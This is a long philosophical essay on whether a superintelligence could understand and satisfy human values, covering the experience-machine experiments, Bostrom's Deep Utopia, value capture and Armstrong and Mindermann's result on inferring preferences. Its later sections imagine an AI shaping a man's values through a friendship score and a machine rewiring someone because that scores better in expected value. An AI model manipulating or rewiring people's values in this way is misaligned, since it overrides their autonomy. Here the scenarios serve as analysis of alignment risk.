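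This reply suits the present question because it is strongest for joys. Skarsaune thinks evolution has less influence on other judgements, since Christian ethics, for example, rejects the natural tendency to repay harm with harm. But evolution also shaped the belief that pleasure is good, so the reply won't persuade anyone who distrusts all beliefs shaped by evolution.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the possibility that Street dismisses, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common response: Street's argument would equally undermine realism about reasons for belief. Someone who doubts the worth of friendship because of the evidence about evolution is treating evidence as a reason for belief, and evolution shaped that habit too. An opponent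 could reply that the habit has some support, since ancestors who ignored evidence of a nearby lion got eaten, but this reply also appeals to evidence.

The two sides are closer on pleasure and pain than on value in general. Street points out that some patients report feeling the same sensation as before but no longer minding it after certain drugs or operations. Street argues that if a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be hard to say what was still bad about it. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit meant that pain's badness doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it, not that pain would be bad even for someone who didn't mind it. Both sides can therefore accept that the taste of a peach is good for someone partly because they like it, even if sugar and our ancestors' hunger explain why they like it.

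### Feelings beyond control

Another objection, which doesn't depend on any false belief, is that part of the charm of emotions is that they can't be controlled, an idea Yudkowsky credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa develops a similar idea in *The Uncontrollability of the World*, which D’Ambrosio reviews in *Control Everything* (2021). The book opens with a child's first snowfall of the winter, an unexpected gift. To be moved by something, a person must respond to it and be open to changing, and nobody can guarantee this. Rosa thinks people who control something completely can no longer be moved by it. Much of the appeal of sport and love comes from not knowing what will happen.

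Understanding something is different from controlling it. Forecasters understand snow well enough to predict it, but they can't make it fall, and a child watching it may not have heard the forecast. Rosa also accepts that people can control a thing without controlling their experience of it. For example, people can play a favourite record whenever they like, but they can't decide to be moved by it.

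A superintelligence might remove even that limit by letting people adjust their emotions directly. They could decline, but a widower who knew he could switch off his grief might come to feel that he was only choosing to grieve. Yudkowsky would deal with this by changing the mind further, so that knowing a feeling could be controlled no longer made it seem fake. That would end the discomfort, but someone who thinks the feeling really would be fake has no reason to agree to the change.

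Yudkowsky has doubts about some changes of this kind. He imagines someone living in a simulation as Scully, from the television series *The X-Files*. She knows that her partner Mulder is a puppet run by an AI, but has rearranged her emotions so that she is still desperate to save him. Yudkowsky thinks this may be self-delusion. Unlike enjoying a snowfall, her fear makes sense only if someone else exists who needs saving.

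### Values that rest on beliefs

Whether an explanation threatens a value therefore depends largely on what the person has to believe in order to value it.

| What someone values | What they have to believe | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The taste of a peach | Nothing in particular | Nothing |
| The colours of a rainbow | Nothing in particular | Nothing |
| A rainbow as a bridge to the gods | The bridge exists | The physics of raindrops |
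| A friend's affection | The friend cares about them | Learning that someone pays the friend |
| A mazurka as one person's sorrow | Somebody felt that sorrow | Learning that a program like EMI wrote it |

An explanation can remove one reason for loving something and leave another. In Norse myth the rainbow is Bifrost, a bridge to the home of the gods. Someone who loved it for that reason would lose something when they learned about refraction. They could still enjoy the colours, but they needn't feel that knowing the physics makes up for the loss.

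It isn't always clear which belief a value rests on. Suppose a man treasures the fact that his friend chose him freely. If "freely" means that nothing caused the choice, a complete account of the friend's brain would refute the belief, because it would include the causes. If it means that nobody paid, tricked or pressured the friend, the same account might confirm the belief. Most people have probably never had to decide which they mean.

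One way to find out is to compare how they would react to different kinds of news. The man might shrug on hearing that his friend's affection has a cause in the brain, but be devastated to learn that his mother had hired the friend. That would suggest he cares that the friendship involves no payment or trickery. Someone equally upset by the brain's role may have wanted the friend's choice to have no causes. An explanation could take away something that person valued, even if everyone else's friendships survived it.

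The woman with the Cube may enjoy it for more than one reason. She can take pleasure in the colours and the click of the turning faces without holding any particular belief, but her pride depends on believing that she is solving it herself. A complete account of her brain would support that belief, because it would show her working out the moves. If the watcher opened the Cube and found a hidden motor that had been correcting her mistakes, she might still like the click, but she would have good reason to lose her pride.

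## The view that some values are lost when someone else satisfies them

The hidden motor would spoil the pride of the woman with the Cube by doing part of the solving for her, not by explaining anything to her. On one view, people should fear similar harm from a superintelligence that knows them well. It could understand what they value without harming them, but it might harm them by supplying it.

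Whether a superintelligence can supply something depends on exactly what the person wants. Anyone can solve the Cube for the woman if she only wants it solved, but nobody else can satisfy her wish to solve it herself. A superintelligence could make her believe she had solved it, or change her so that she no longer cared who did. Either might be easy, but neither would fulfil her original wish.

### The experience machine

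In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believes they are really writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

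Nozick expects most readers to refuse to enter the tank. He argues that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. The tank also confines them, he says, to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality.

He then imagines machines that would fill these gaps. A transformation machine could make people brave or witty, but Nozick thinks nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. A result machine would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced. The most disturbing thing about all these machines, he writes, is "their living of our lives for us".

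The result machine is the one most like a helpful superintelligence, because it involves no deception. If someone uses it to cure a disease, the patients really are well, so anything missing must be the user's own part in the cure.

Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989 and asked what people would wish for their children. Few would choose a very satisfying life in which critics only pretended to admire the child's work and a seemingly loving spouse was having affairs. The child would enjoy the admiration because they believed it was real, and they would want it to be real. Nozick did not object to using the machine for a while, since it might teach people something or give them harmless pleasure.

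### Testing the refusal

For decades, most philosophers thought this refusal refuted hedonism. Experiments after about 2010 made them less confident, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 students, and 84% preferred reality. Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are for no good reason, may explain some of these answers, since the students believed they were already living in reality.

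Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks if you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard told one group of students nothing about their real lives, another group that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

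Reversing the choice doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers therefore asked students to advise a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people online a similar question, but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way.

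Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to asking people what they themselves should do, with clearer wording than Nozick's. One group also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact whether or not the participant entered one.

| Scenario | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's scenario | 79 | 16% |
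| Already in the machine, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Own choice, clearer wording | 140 | 42% |
| Own choice, family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

If status quo bias explained everything, De Brigard's students should have chosen to stay in the machine about as often as Weijers's chose to stay in reality. Fewer than half did when they knew nothing about their real lives. The groups were small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds, but 84% is very unlikely. In another version, De Brigard told students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay. In a similar test by Basil Smith on a more varied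 group, 71% did. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still argues that such biases influence people's refusal of the machine, and points out that people already find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

Weijers also tested scenarios between Nozick's and Boris's, which show how much each change contributed to the 40-point difference. Removing distractions from the scenario accounted for 16 points, probably because a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine had ignored its terms, for example by worrying that it would break down. Choosing for a stranger and giving that stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality accounted for 12 points each. Only these last two changes were meant to weaken status quo bias. Even after all three, 45% of students told Boris to choose the less enjoyable life, which suggests that many people value something besides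 pleasure.

Rowland's result is less decisive than it looks. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, and anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism has a reason to choose reality if they give up no pleasure by doing so. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference. But the study doesn't show how much pleasure they would have given up for reality. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight, which would explain why so many more of De Brigard's students chose the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco.

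For many people, being in touch with reality seems to mean being with particular people. In the 2018 study, the share of participants choosing the machine rose by 26 percentage points when everyone they loved had already gone. *There's no place like home* (Weijers 2019) concludes that for many people, going home means going to where their loved ones are. This partly supports Nozick, because someone who wants their actual sister rather than a perfect imitation wants more than an experience. But losing everyone would also make reality much less pleasant, so the rise doesn't measure only how much people value real company.

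The closest test of Nozick's claim that people want to do things themselves is a change of wording between two of Weijers's experiments. In the 2011 scenario, people in the machine really made their own decisions, and 60% of 124 students advised Boris to choose it. In the later scenario, people only felt as if they made their own decisions, and 55% of students advised him to choose it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Few students may have noticed the new wording, or they may have cared less than Nozick about who was making the decisions.

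People's answers also depend on how the pleasure is delivered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that would make people feel wonderful without changing what they perceived. By contrast, only 5.3% of people in a study by Inglis wanted a future in which machines gave every sentient being constant pure pleasure.

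Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the scenario were only slightly more consistent than other people's, so asking experts doesn't settle the matter. The experiments weaken the claim that almost everyone would refuse the machine on reflection, but they don't show that pleasure is all people want.

### A world that needs nobody's help

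A superintelligence could raise the problem of the result machine just by doing everything better than people can. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about the world that might follow, which he calls post-instrumental because human effort would serve no practical purpose in it.

Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy means machines have taken over people's jobs. Bostrom thinks a culture that valued hobbies, sport and conversation could largely deal with this. Deep redundancy means hobbies lose their practical point as well. Someone who jogs to keep fit could have tiny robots condition their body while they slept, and someone studying Italian could have an AI edit the language into their brain.

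*New Book Summary* notes that people in such a world might even be autopotent, meaning able to change themselves at will, so anyone who wanted to be more patient could become so without practising. They could also give themselves a feeling of purpose, so their lives needn't feel empty. But Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that people might feel their lives were meaningful and be wrong.

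Even this world couldn't supply everything people want. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who can't both be satisfied, no matter how much wealth there is, because each wants the biggest yacht in the world.

In the same interview, Bostrom says practical needs, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, give people's lives a shape, much as an exoskeleton holds an insect's soft parts together. He asks whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs", and looks for other things that could give life structure.

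Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds the appreciation of beauty and truth. People could improve their minds to enjoy art that is beyond anyone today. If they ever exhausted that art, he suggests, they could adjust their sense of what is interesting and notice finer differences. Some pleasures don't depend on novelty at all. He writes that the 162,330th cup of tea (one more than Peer's 162,329 table legs) may be as valuable as one drunk a century earlier.

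Tradition is harder for a machine to take over. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone else, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom calls values like these "quiet" and thinks people could pay them more attention once urgent needs no longer distract them. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* also lists enchantment among his sources of purpose. Enchantment is roughly the opposite of the disenchantment Weber described, and means that people find their surroundings full of significance and not merely useful.

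People could also give one another purposes. In one of Bostrom's examples, a person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so the friend has someone to save from sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of an athlete competing for a community that cares about the result. The Independent mentions a more ordinary case from the book, making a gift by hand for someone you love.

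The handmade gift is a more convincing example than the pledge. A man who asks his sister to knit him a scarf does so because he wants one she made, not to keep her busy, and a better scarf from a machine would be no substitute. The person who made the pledge created a problem for someone else to solve, and could presumably end the sadness without anyone climbing a mountain. A purpose given by someone else seems to work best when the giver really wants the thing done and wants that particular person to do it.

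On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people in a post-instrumental world couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good. Hammerton finds Bostrom's own theory of meaning plausible but says he doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that rich experiences could make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another, which Bostrom's book doesn't give.

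Another review, *Book review* on the website GreaterWrong, argues that Bostrom worries too much about the values of people like himself, academics in rich Western societies. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer thinks this is a better answer than most of Bostrom's. If so, part of the problem may be limited to people who have built their lives around achievement.

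### Chosen obstacles

Bostrom's other answer is artificial purpose, in which people set themselves a goal that rules out the easy ways of reaching it. A golfer wants to get the ball into eighteen holes with a golf club, even though carrying it round by hand would be easier. A climber on Everest doesn't envy someone who takes a helicopter to the summit. A superintelligence can't do these things for people, because part of what people want is to do them within those limits.

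Harvey Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025) traces this idea to Suits, who defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this definition, a convict breaking stones isn't playing a game, because he didn't choose the work, and neither is a surgeon, because the patient needs someone to overcome the obstacles. But it covers learning a piano piece for pleasure and racing to the South Pole, so Lederman prefers the name "artificial projects".

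These projects can preserve much of what people like about work, including effort, growing skill and the possibility of failure. Alexander doubts that all of this would survive complete understanding. In his example, a computer can use a weightlifter's genes and training to predict exactly how much they will be able to lift in two years. A few people with the best genes would then compete to follow the perfect training plan, and one of them might lose only because they missed a session to attend their mother's funeral.

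That would ruin much of the suspense of competition, but competition is only one reason to lift weights. Most people who enter a marathon know they won't win it. A lifter could also choose not to look at the prediction, and would still have to do the lifting. Alexander's example therefore shows that the capture claim threatens contests more than personal projects.

Another difficulty is that some climbers may feel Everest doesn't count if a machine will rescue them whenever they fall. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines don't operate. Alexander asks what should happen when someone in a crevasse regrets entering such a zone and shouts for help. A rescue would mean the danger was never quite real, but refusing one would mean letting someone die for the sake of a game when they could easily have been saved.

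Chosen obstacles also can't replace being needed. A retired nurse could take up climbing and find it as absorbing as nursing, but nobody would be better off because she reached the top. She could pretend to nurse people who weren't ill, but if she valued relieving pain, she wouldn't be relieving any. One reader of Lederman's essay thought most people would find life hopeless without goals that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics like himself may be worse than others at finding meaning outside work, but neither of them offered evidence.

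### Grieving for needed work

In his essay, Lederman considers what would be lost if machines did all the work, starting with discovery. He grew up thinking that discovering something was one of life's great prizes. If discovery is valuable in itself, machines that discovered everything first would take something irreplaceable from people.

Lederman now rejects this argument. Alexander Fleming saved a huge number of lives by discovering penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had been any worse. Lederman concludes that discovery matters for what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the end of someone's illness.

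The example is good evidence that being first doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that only the results do. Suppose Fleming had found the alien's notes in a drawer and copied out the recipe. He would have saved just as many people but arguably achieved less. If so, there is some value in working something out yourself. People could still have that even if machines had discovered everything, provided they didn't look up the answer. Lederman allows for something similar when he says that understanding certain truths may be good in itself, whoever understood them first.

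Lederman thinks needed work is different because meeting other people's important needs is good in itself for the person who does it, so the end of such work would be a real loss. Some pessimists go further and think nothing could make up for it. Lederman finds a version of this view in the young Karl Marx, who held that people fully realise their nature by producing things for one another.

Against the pessimists, Lederman points out that much work is miserable. In 2021, a former factory worker in Sichuan named Luo Huazhang wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", about giving up the search for a bearable job and doing as he pleased. The post appealed to many overworked young people in China. Lederman also thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it left nobody to rescue. This is a good reason not to withhold a cure to preserve doctors' sense of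 purpose, but it doesn't show that the doctors lose nothing, and Lederman doesn't think it does.

Lederman himself compares the end of needed work to the decline of the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. Chestnuts were once so important there that the dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and dried chestnuts that have been seasoned and boiled. Young people no longer speak these dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this, though even the old people don't wish to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects the end of needed work to be the same kind of loss, which people could reasonably grieve even if the new world were much better overall.

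Against these losses he sets love, friendship, extraordinary art, artificial projects and the work of shaping one's own character. Like Bostrom, he doesn't say how to weigh them against the losses. Nobody can yet compare the two ways of life from experience, as the old people of the valley can, because nobody has lived in a post-instrumental world.

It can be hard to weigh the value of caring for one's own children against the quality of the care. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might hand over much of this work to a robot that never lost its patience, since it would be selfish to insist on doing it themselves if they did it worse. Lederman is unsure, because many of the needs involved are small and the value of helping one another may outweigh the harm of doing it badly. A girl may also want her father in particular to read her bedtime story, which a robot can't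 provide even if it has a better voice.

Lederman's argument doesn't console him. He says he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, and that he would feel his world had collapsed if a machine outdid him at philosophy. But he suspects he is out of date, and expects later generations to live happily with different values. This leaves open whether a world that satisfied those people would preserve what he cares about or replace it.

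### Changing people to fit the supply

People's values can change to match whatever is easiest to provide. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens without brain surgery or force. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or only half formed encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, in their surroundings. They adopt it unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

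One of Nguyen's relatives planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits to count their steps. John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbits gave them a clear score for walking, but they had no such score for the opera.

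People can track a number without undergoing value capture. Someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't. They are still judging the step count by their fuller idea of health. In value capture, they no longer make this check, though they may still say that health is what they care about.

Consent doesn't solve the problem either. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them, but Nguyen objects that ready-made values fit badly, like clothes off the rack. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home feeling restored. If the scale had captured his values, he would have kept chasing harder climbs.

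Value capture could make it true that a superintelligence can trivially satisfy human values. Suppose a man values friendship. A superintelligence can't easily supply friends who have freely chosen him, but it can give him a daily friendship score and raise it with a few pleasant messages. At first he uses the score as a rough guide. Later he stays at home with his messages because an evening with an old friend would earn fewer points. Once he cares only about the score, the superintelligence can satisfy him with almost no effort.

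The man in this story ends up satisfied because he has stopped wanting friendship, not because anyone has found an easy way to provide it. Someone who asked him at the end whether he was satisfied might wrongly conclude from his answer that human values had been simple all along. The result resembles Muehlhauser and Helm's machine, which rewires everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground, but the man could have agreed to each small step.

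Nguyen's argument may not cover every such case. He mainly criticises measures that large institutions use, which are crude because thousands of people have to apply them in the same way. A superintelligence could design a different measure for each person. His argument also assumes that people can tell a value doesn't suit them because they feel bored and miserable, as he did on the difficult climbs. A superintelligence could remove the boredom, or an autopotent person could remove it themselves, as Peer did with his table legs. The man with the friendship score might then be cheerful and absorbed for the rest of his life.

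An objection to that life has to rest on something other than how it feels, such as the idea that controlling the details of one's own values is good in itself. Nguyen finds this idea appealing but hasn't decided whether it is right, since everyone gets many of their values from other people. In Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering*, he calls value capture "the new bad faith", using the existentialists' term for pretending to have no choice. That criticism doesn't apply to someone who considered the change carefully and wanted it.

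One could also judge the change by the values the person had before it. A commenter on the GreaterWrong review doubted that people would stay sad about having no philosophical breakthroughs left to make when they could engineer the sadness away. If Lederman lost only the sadness, he could still love working things out for himself. If he lost that love too, he would lose something he now values, even though he would no longer miss it.

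This standard can't require that people approve of every change in advance, because they often come to love things they couldn't have appreciated before. A friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz by showing him what thrilled her about it. He thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still loved exactly the same things in it as she did. Unlike the man with the friendship score, he still had to find out for himself what he valued.

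## Whether knowing how people work tells you what they value

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that perfect predictions of someone's behaviour don't reveal what they want. According to the capture claim, a superintelligence could tell anyone what they value. But being able to predict everything Nguyen would ever do wouldn't be enough for it to tell him what he values and save him years of climbing and listening.

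They imagine a machine that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It has nothing left to learn from watching, so any remaining doubt about the person's values doesn't come from a lack of observations. The machine tries to split the behaviour into two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner turns these scores into actions. A good planner gets high scores, while a flawed one might forget things or give in to temptation. Together they form a planner-reward pair, which fits the person if

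planner(reward) = behaviour

### A slice of cake

Suppose a man tells his friends he is on a diet and then eats a slice of cake. At least three pairs fit what he did.

| What he wants | Score for eating | Score for leaving it | How he plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest score |
| To avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats by reflex, whatever the scores |

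Most people would prefer another account. Perhaps the pleasure of the cake is worth 4 to him and the later harm to his health is 6, but his planner halves the value of anything in the future. The calculation then gives 4 − 3 = 1, so he eats the cake, although by his own values he ends up 2 worse off.

Watching him for longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose he puts the biscuits on a high shelf on Monday and fetches a chair to reach them on Tuesday. This fits a man fighting temptation, but it also fits a perfect planner who wants the biscuits on the shelf on Monday and off it on Tuesday. The machine can always build an account of the second kind by scoring whatever he does in each situation as 1 and everything else as 0. It can build the perverse account by reversing the signs, and the reflex account is just a list of what he does.

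Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the scores. The man's behaviour doesn't rule out that he wants above all to fill the universe with paperclips and is extremely bad at it.

A machine that tried to help him could therefore do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function it can't rule out that places its result at least halfway from the best possible to the worst. Suppose the man's possible futures score from 0 to 100 by some set of values, and the machine's plan scores 70. The plan falls 30 short of the best future by those values, but 70 short if he has exactly the opposite values. The two shortfalls add up to 100 for any plan, so at least one must be 50 or more.

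### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out the odd accounts of the man. They measure simplicity by description length, and their proof has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can recover the behaviour by running the planner on the scores, which takes one short extra instruction. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
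2. Anyone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into one of the odd pairs with another short instruction, such as "want nothing, and do this".
3. So each odd pair is almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.

In symbols, if K is description length and c is the length of these extra instructions,

K(odd pair) ≤ K(shortest pair that fits) + c

If the shortest pair took a million bits and the instructions took 300, no odd pair would need more than 1,000,300.

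Simplicity also can't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite. Any account of the man that his closest friends would accept can be changed by reversing all the scores and having the planner treat every score as if it had the opposite sign. The two changes cancel out, so the new pair of scores and planner predicts the same behaviour and needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the right pair. "Reasonable" has no settled definition, but the instructions in the proof are short in most ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

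They go further and conjecture that the sensible account of a person is much longer than the odd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible account of the man might therefore contain information about the person who wrote it. This is good evidence that the account is long, but not proof. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible account is still about the same length as its reversal.

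### Assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let a machine infer the rest from behaviour.

Economists and computer scientists usually assume that people plan well, apart from some random noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in both fields that uses this assumption to infer preferences. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The assumption does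 little harm in this case because most people are fairly good at getting to work.

It does more harm with the cake. In a common version, the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference between their scores:

odds of eating = e^(score for eating − score for leaving it)

If the man eats cake on three evenings out of four, the odds of his eating it are 3 to 1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, the machine concludes that he values eating the cake about 1.1 points more than leaving it. It would reach the same conclusion no matter how much he regretted eating it, because the formula allows for random mistakes but not for a habit of giving in to temptation.

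*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a machine that knew the planner couldn't recover the scores completely. Suppose a commuter who weighs the present and future equally walks through a park. If we add 5 points for being in the park and subtract 5 for stepping into it, every route keeps the same total, so no record of his walks could reveal whether he loves the park. Observing him in enough other surroundings might reveal it, but that would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the planner is also unknown.

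People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices become nearly as good as possible over time. Without further assumptions, an observer can learn only which action that person most prefers in each situation. If a woman always ends up ordering pistachio ice cream, the observer can't tell whether she would choose lemon or chocolate if the pistachio ran out. If she makes random mistakes as the noise formula predicts, her mistakes reveal the rest of her ranking. But to follow that formula exactly, she would need to know exactly how good each flavour was.

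Researchers have also built specific biases into their models. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, wrote programs that infer people's preferences together with flaws such as short-sighted planning. Such a program might treat the man's habit of halving future costs as a flaw, but he would eat just as much cake if he simply cared less about his health in thirty years than about his pleasure tonight. A description of how he chooses doesn't settle whether his impatience is a mistake, because that is a judgement about value.

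*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to all such methods. David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what ought to be, and the essay argues that assuming a framework for values "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". That seems right, but moving the gap can still be useful, because an assumption like "People often give in to nearby pleasures that they don't endorse" is much easier to state and debate than a complete list of what people value.

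### What people say and regret

The machine could also ask the man what he wants. He says he is dieting, and the next morning he says he regrets the cake. But speech is also behaviour, so the odd accounts can explain it. One such account could be that he wants only to say "I regret that" at breakfast and acts perfectly on that desire.

Few people would take this seriously, and believing him is usually sensible. But it still requires a judgement about value, because the machine has to decide that he expresses his real values when he is calm at breakfast and not when he is hungry at night. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

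*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests one reason for such changes, which is that people may have several standards and no fixed way of weighing them. Suppose eating the cake scores 6 for pleasure and 0 for health, and leaving it scores 0 for pleasure and 4 for health. If w is the weight he gives to pleasure, he eats the cake when

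6w > 4(1 − w)

which means when w is above 0.4. If w is 0.3 at breakfast and 0.5 at night, he can sincerely refuse cake in the morning and sincerely choose it in the evening. A machine that asked him to choose once would record a stable preference he doesn't have.

AI companies face this problem when they train chatbots on people's choices between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises them for substituting preferences for values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that the usual method combines deep moral commitments and passing tastes into a single score. Asking people better questions could help, but someone would still have to decide which answers mattered most.

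### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, so a machine that could also see how someone's brain produced the behaviour might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

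If she wants Bob's money, she may call because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob himself, she may call because she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose, and letting him win would flatter him. Her call is the same in both cases, although her goals for the hand are opposite.

Someone who could read Alice's program could tell these apart. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is her estimate of that chance, and the quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

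Finding the labels looks more like science than ethics. If a pattern in Alice's brain rises when she gets good cards and falls when she gets bad ones, that is evidence about what the pattern represents, and we can gather it without deciding what is good for her. This makes looking inside the brain the most promising reply. It could probably rule out the idea that the man wants to avoid everything he pursues, because his brain would presumably contain nothing that represented cake as bad and then reversed the sign.

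A superintelligence that knew exactly how a person works might still find several things that could count as that person's values, such as the wanting and liking that Berridge distinguished. A perfect scan of the woman with the electrode in her thalamus might have shown a craving, some pleasure and a considered wish to stop, but it would not have shown which of these her doctors should respect.

A machine that remained unsure could have a reason to change people. Suppose it is 98% sure that the man's values are the ones he has now, and gives a 2% chance to the idea that he values whatever he happens to be pursuing. Leaving him alone scores 100 on either account. Rewiring him to adore counting grains of sand scores 40 by his present values, but 5,000 on the other account because he can succeed at it endlessly. The average is then

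0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 139.2

so the machine rewires him. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this danger in general terms. In such a case, human values would look easy to satisfy only because the machine had taken an unlikely account of them seriously.

### Whether there is one answer to find

The replies so far depend on there being a right account of what the man values. One popular view is that he values whatever he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. This works well for simple mistakes. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021), Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unfeeling robot made by aliens. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew, so it makes sense to trust his better-informed self.

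Carlsmith finds the view appealing but doubts that it always gives a single answer. A novel might contain no falsehoods but regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it may come to think it showed him a better way to live, but if he doesn't read it, he may think of it as brainwashing. Carlsmith sees no neutral way to decide which version of him is right about whether he ought to read it.

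Knowing everything might also require a very strange mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can describe what happens there only as "kind of like happiness", and it thinks the machines probably aren't conscious. If Carlsmith could create either that world or one full of happy puppies, it would tell him that choosing the puppies was a terrible mistake. He has no obvious way to tell whether it has understood something precious or become alien to him.

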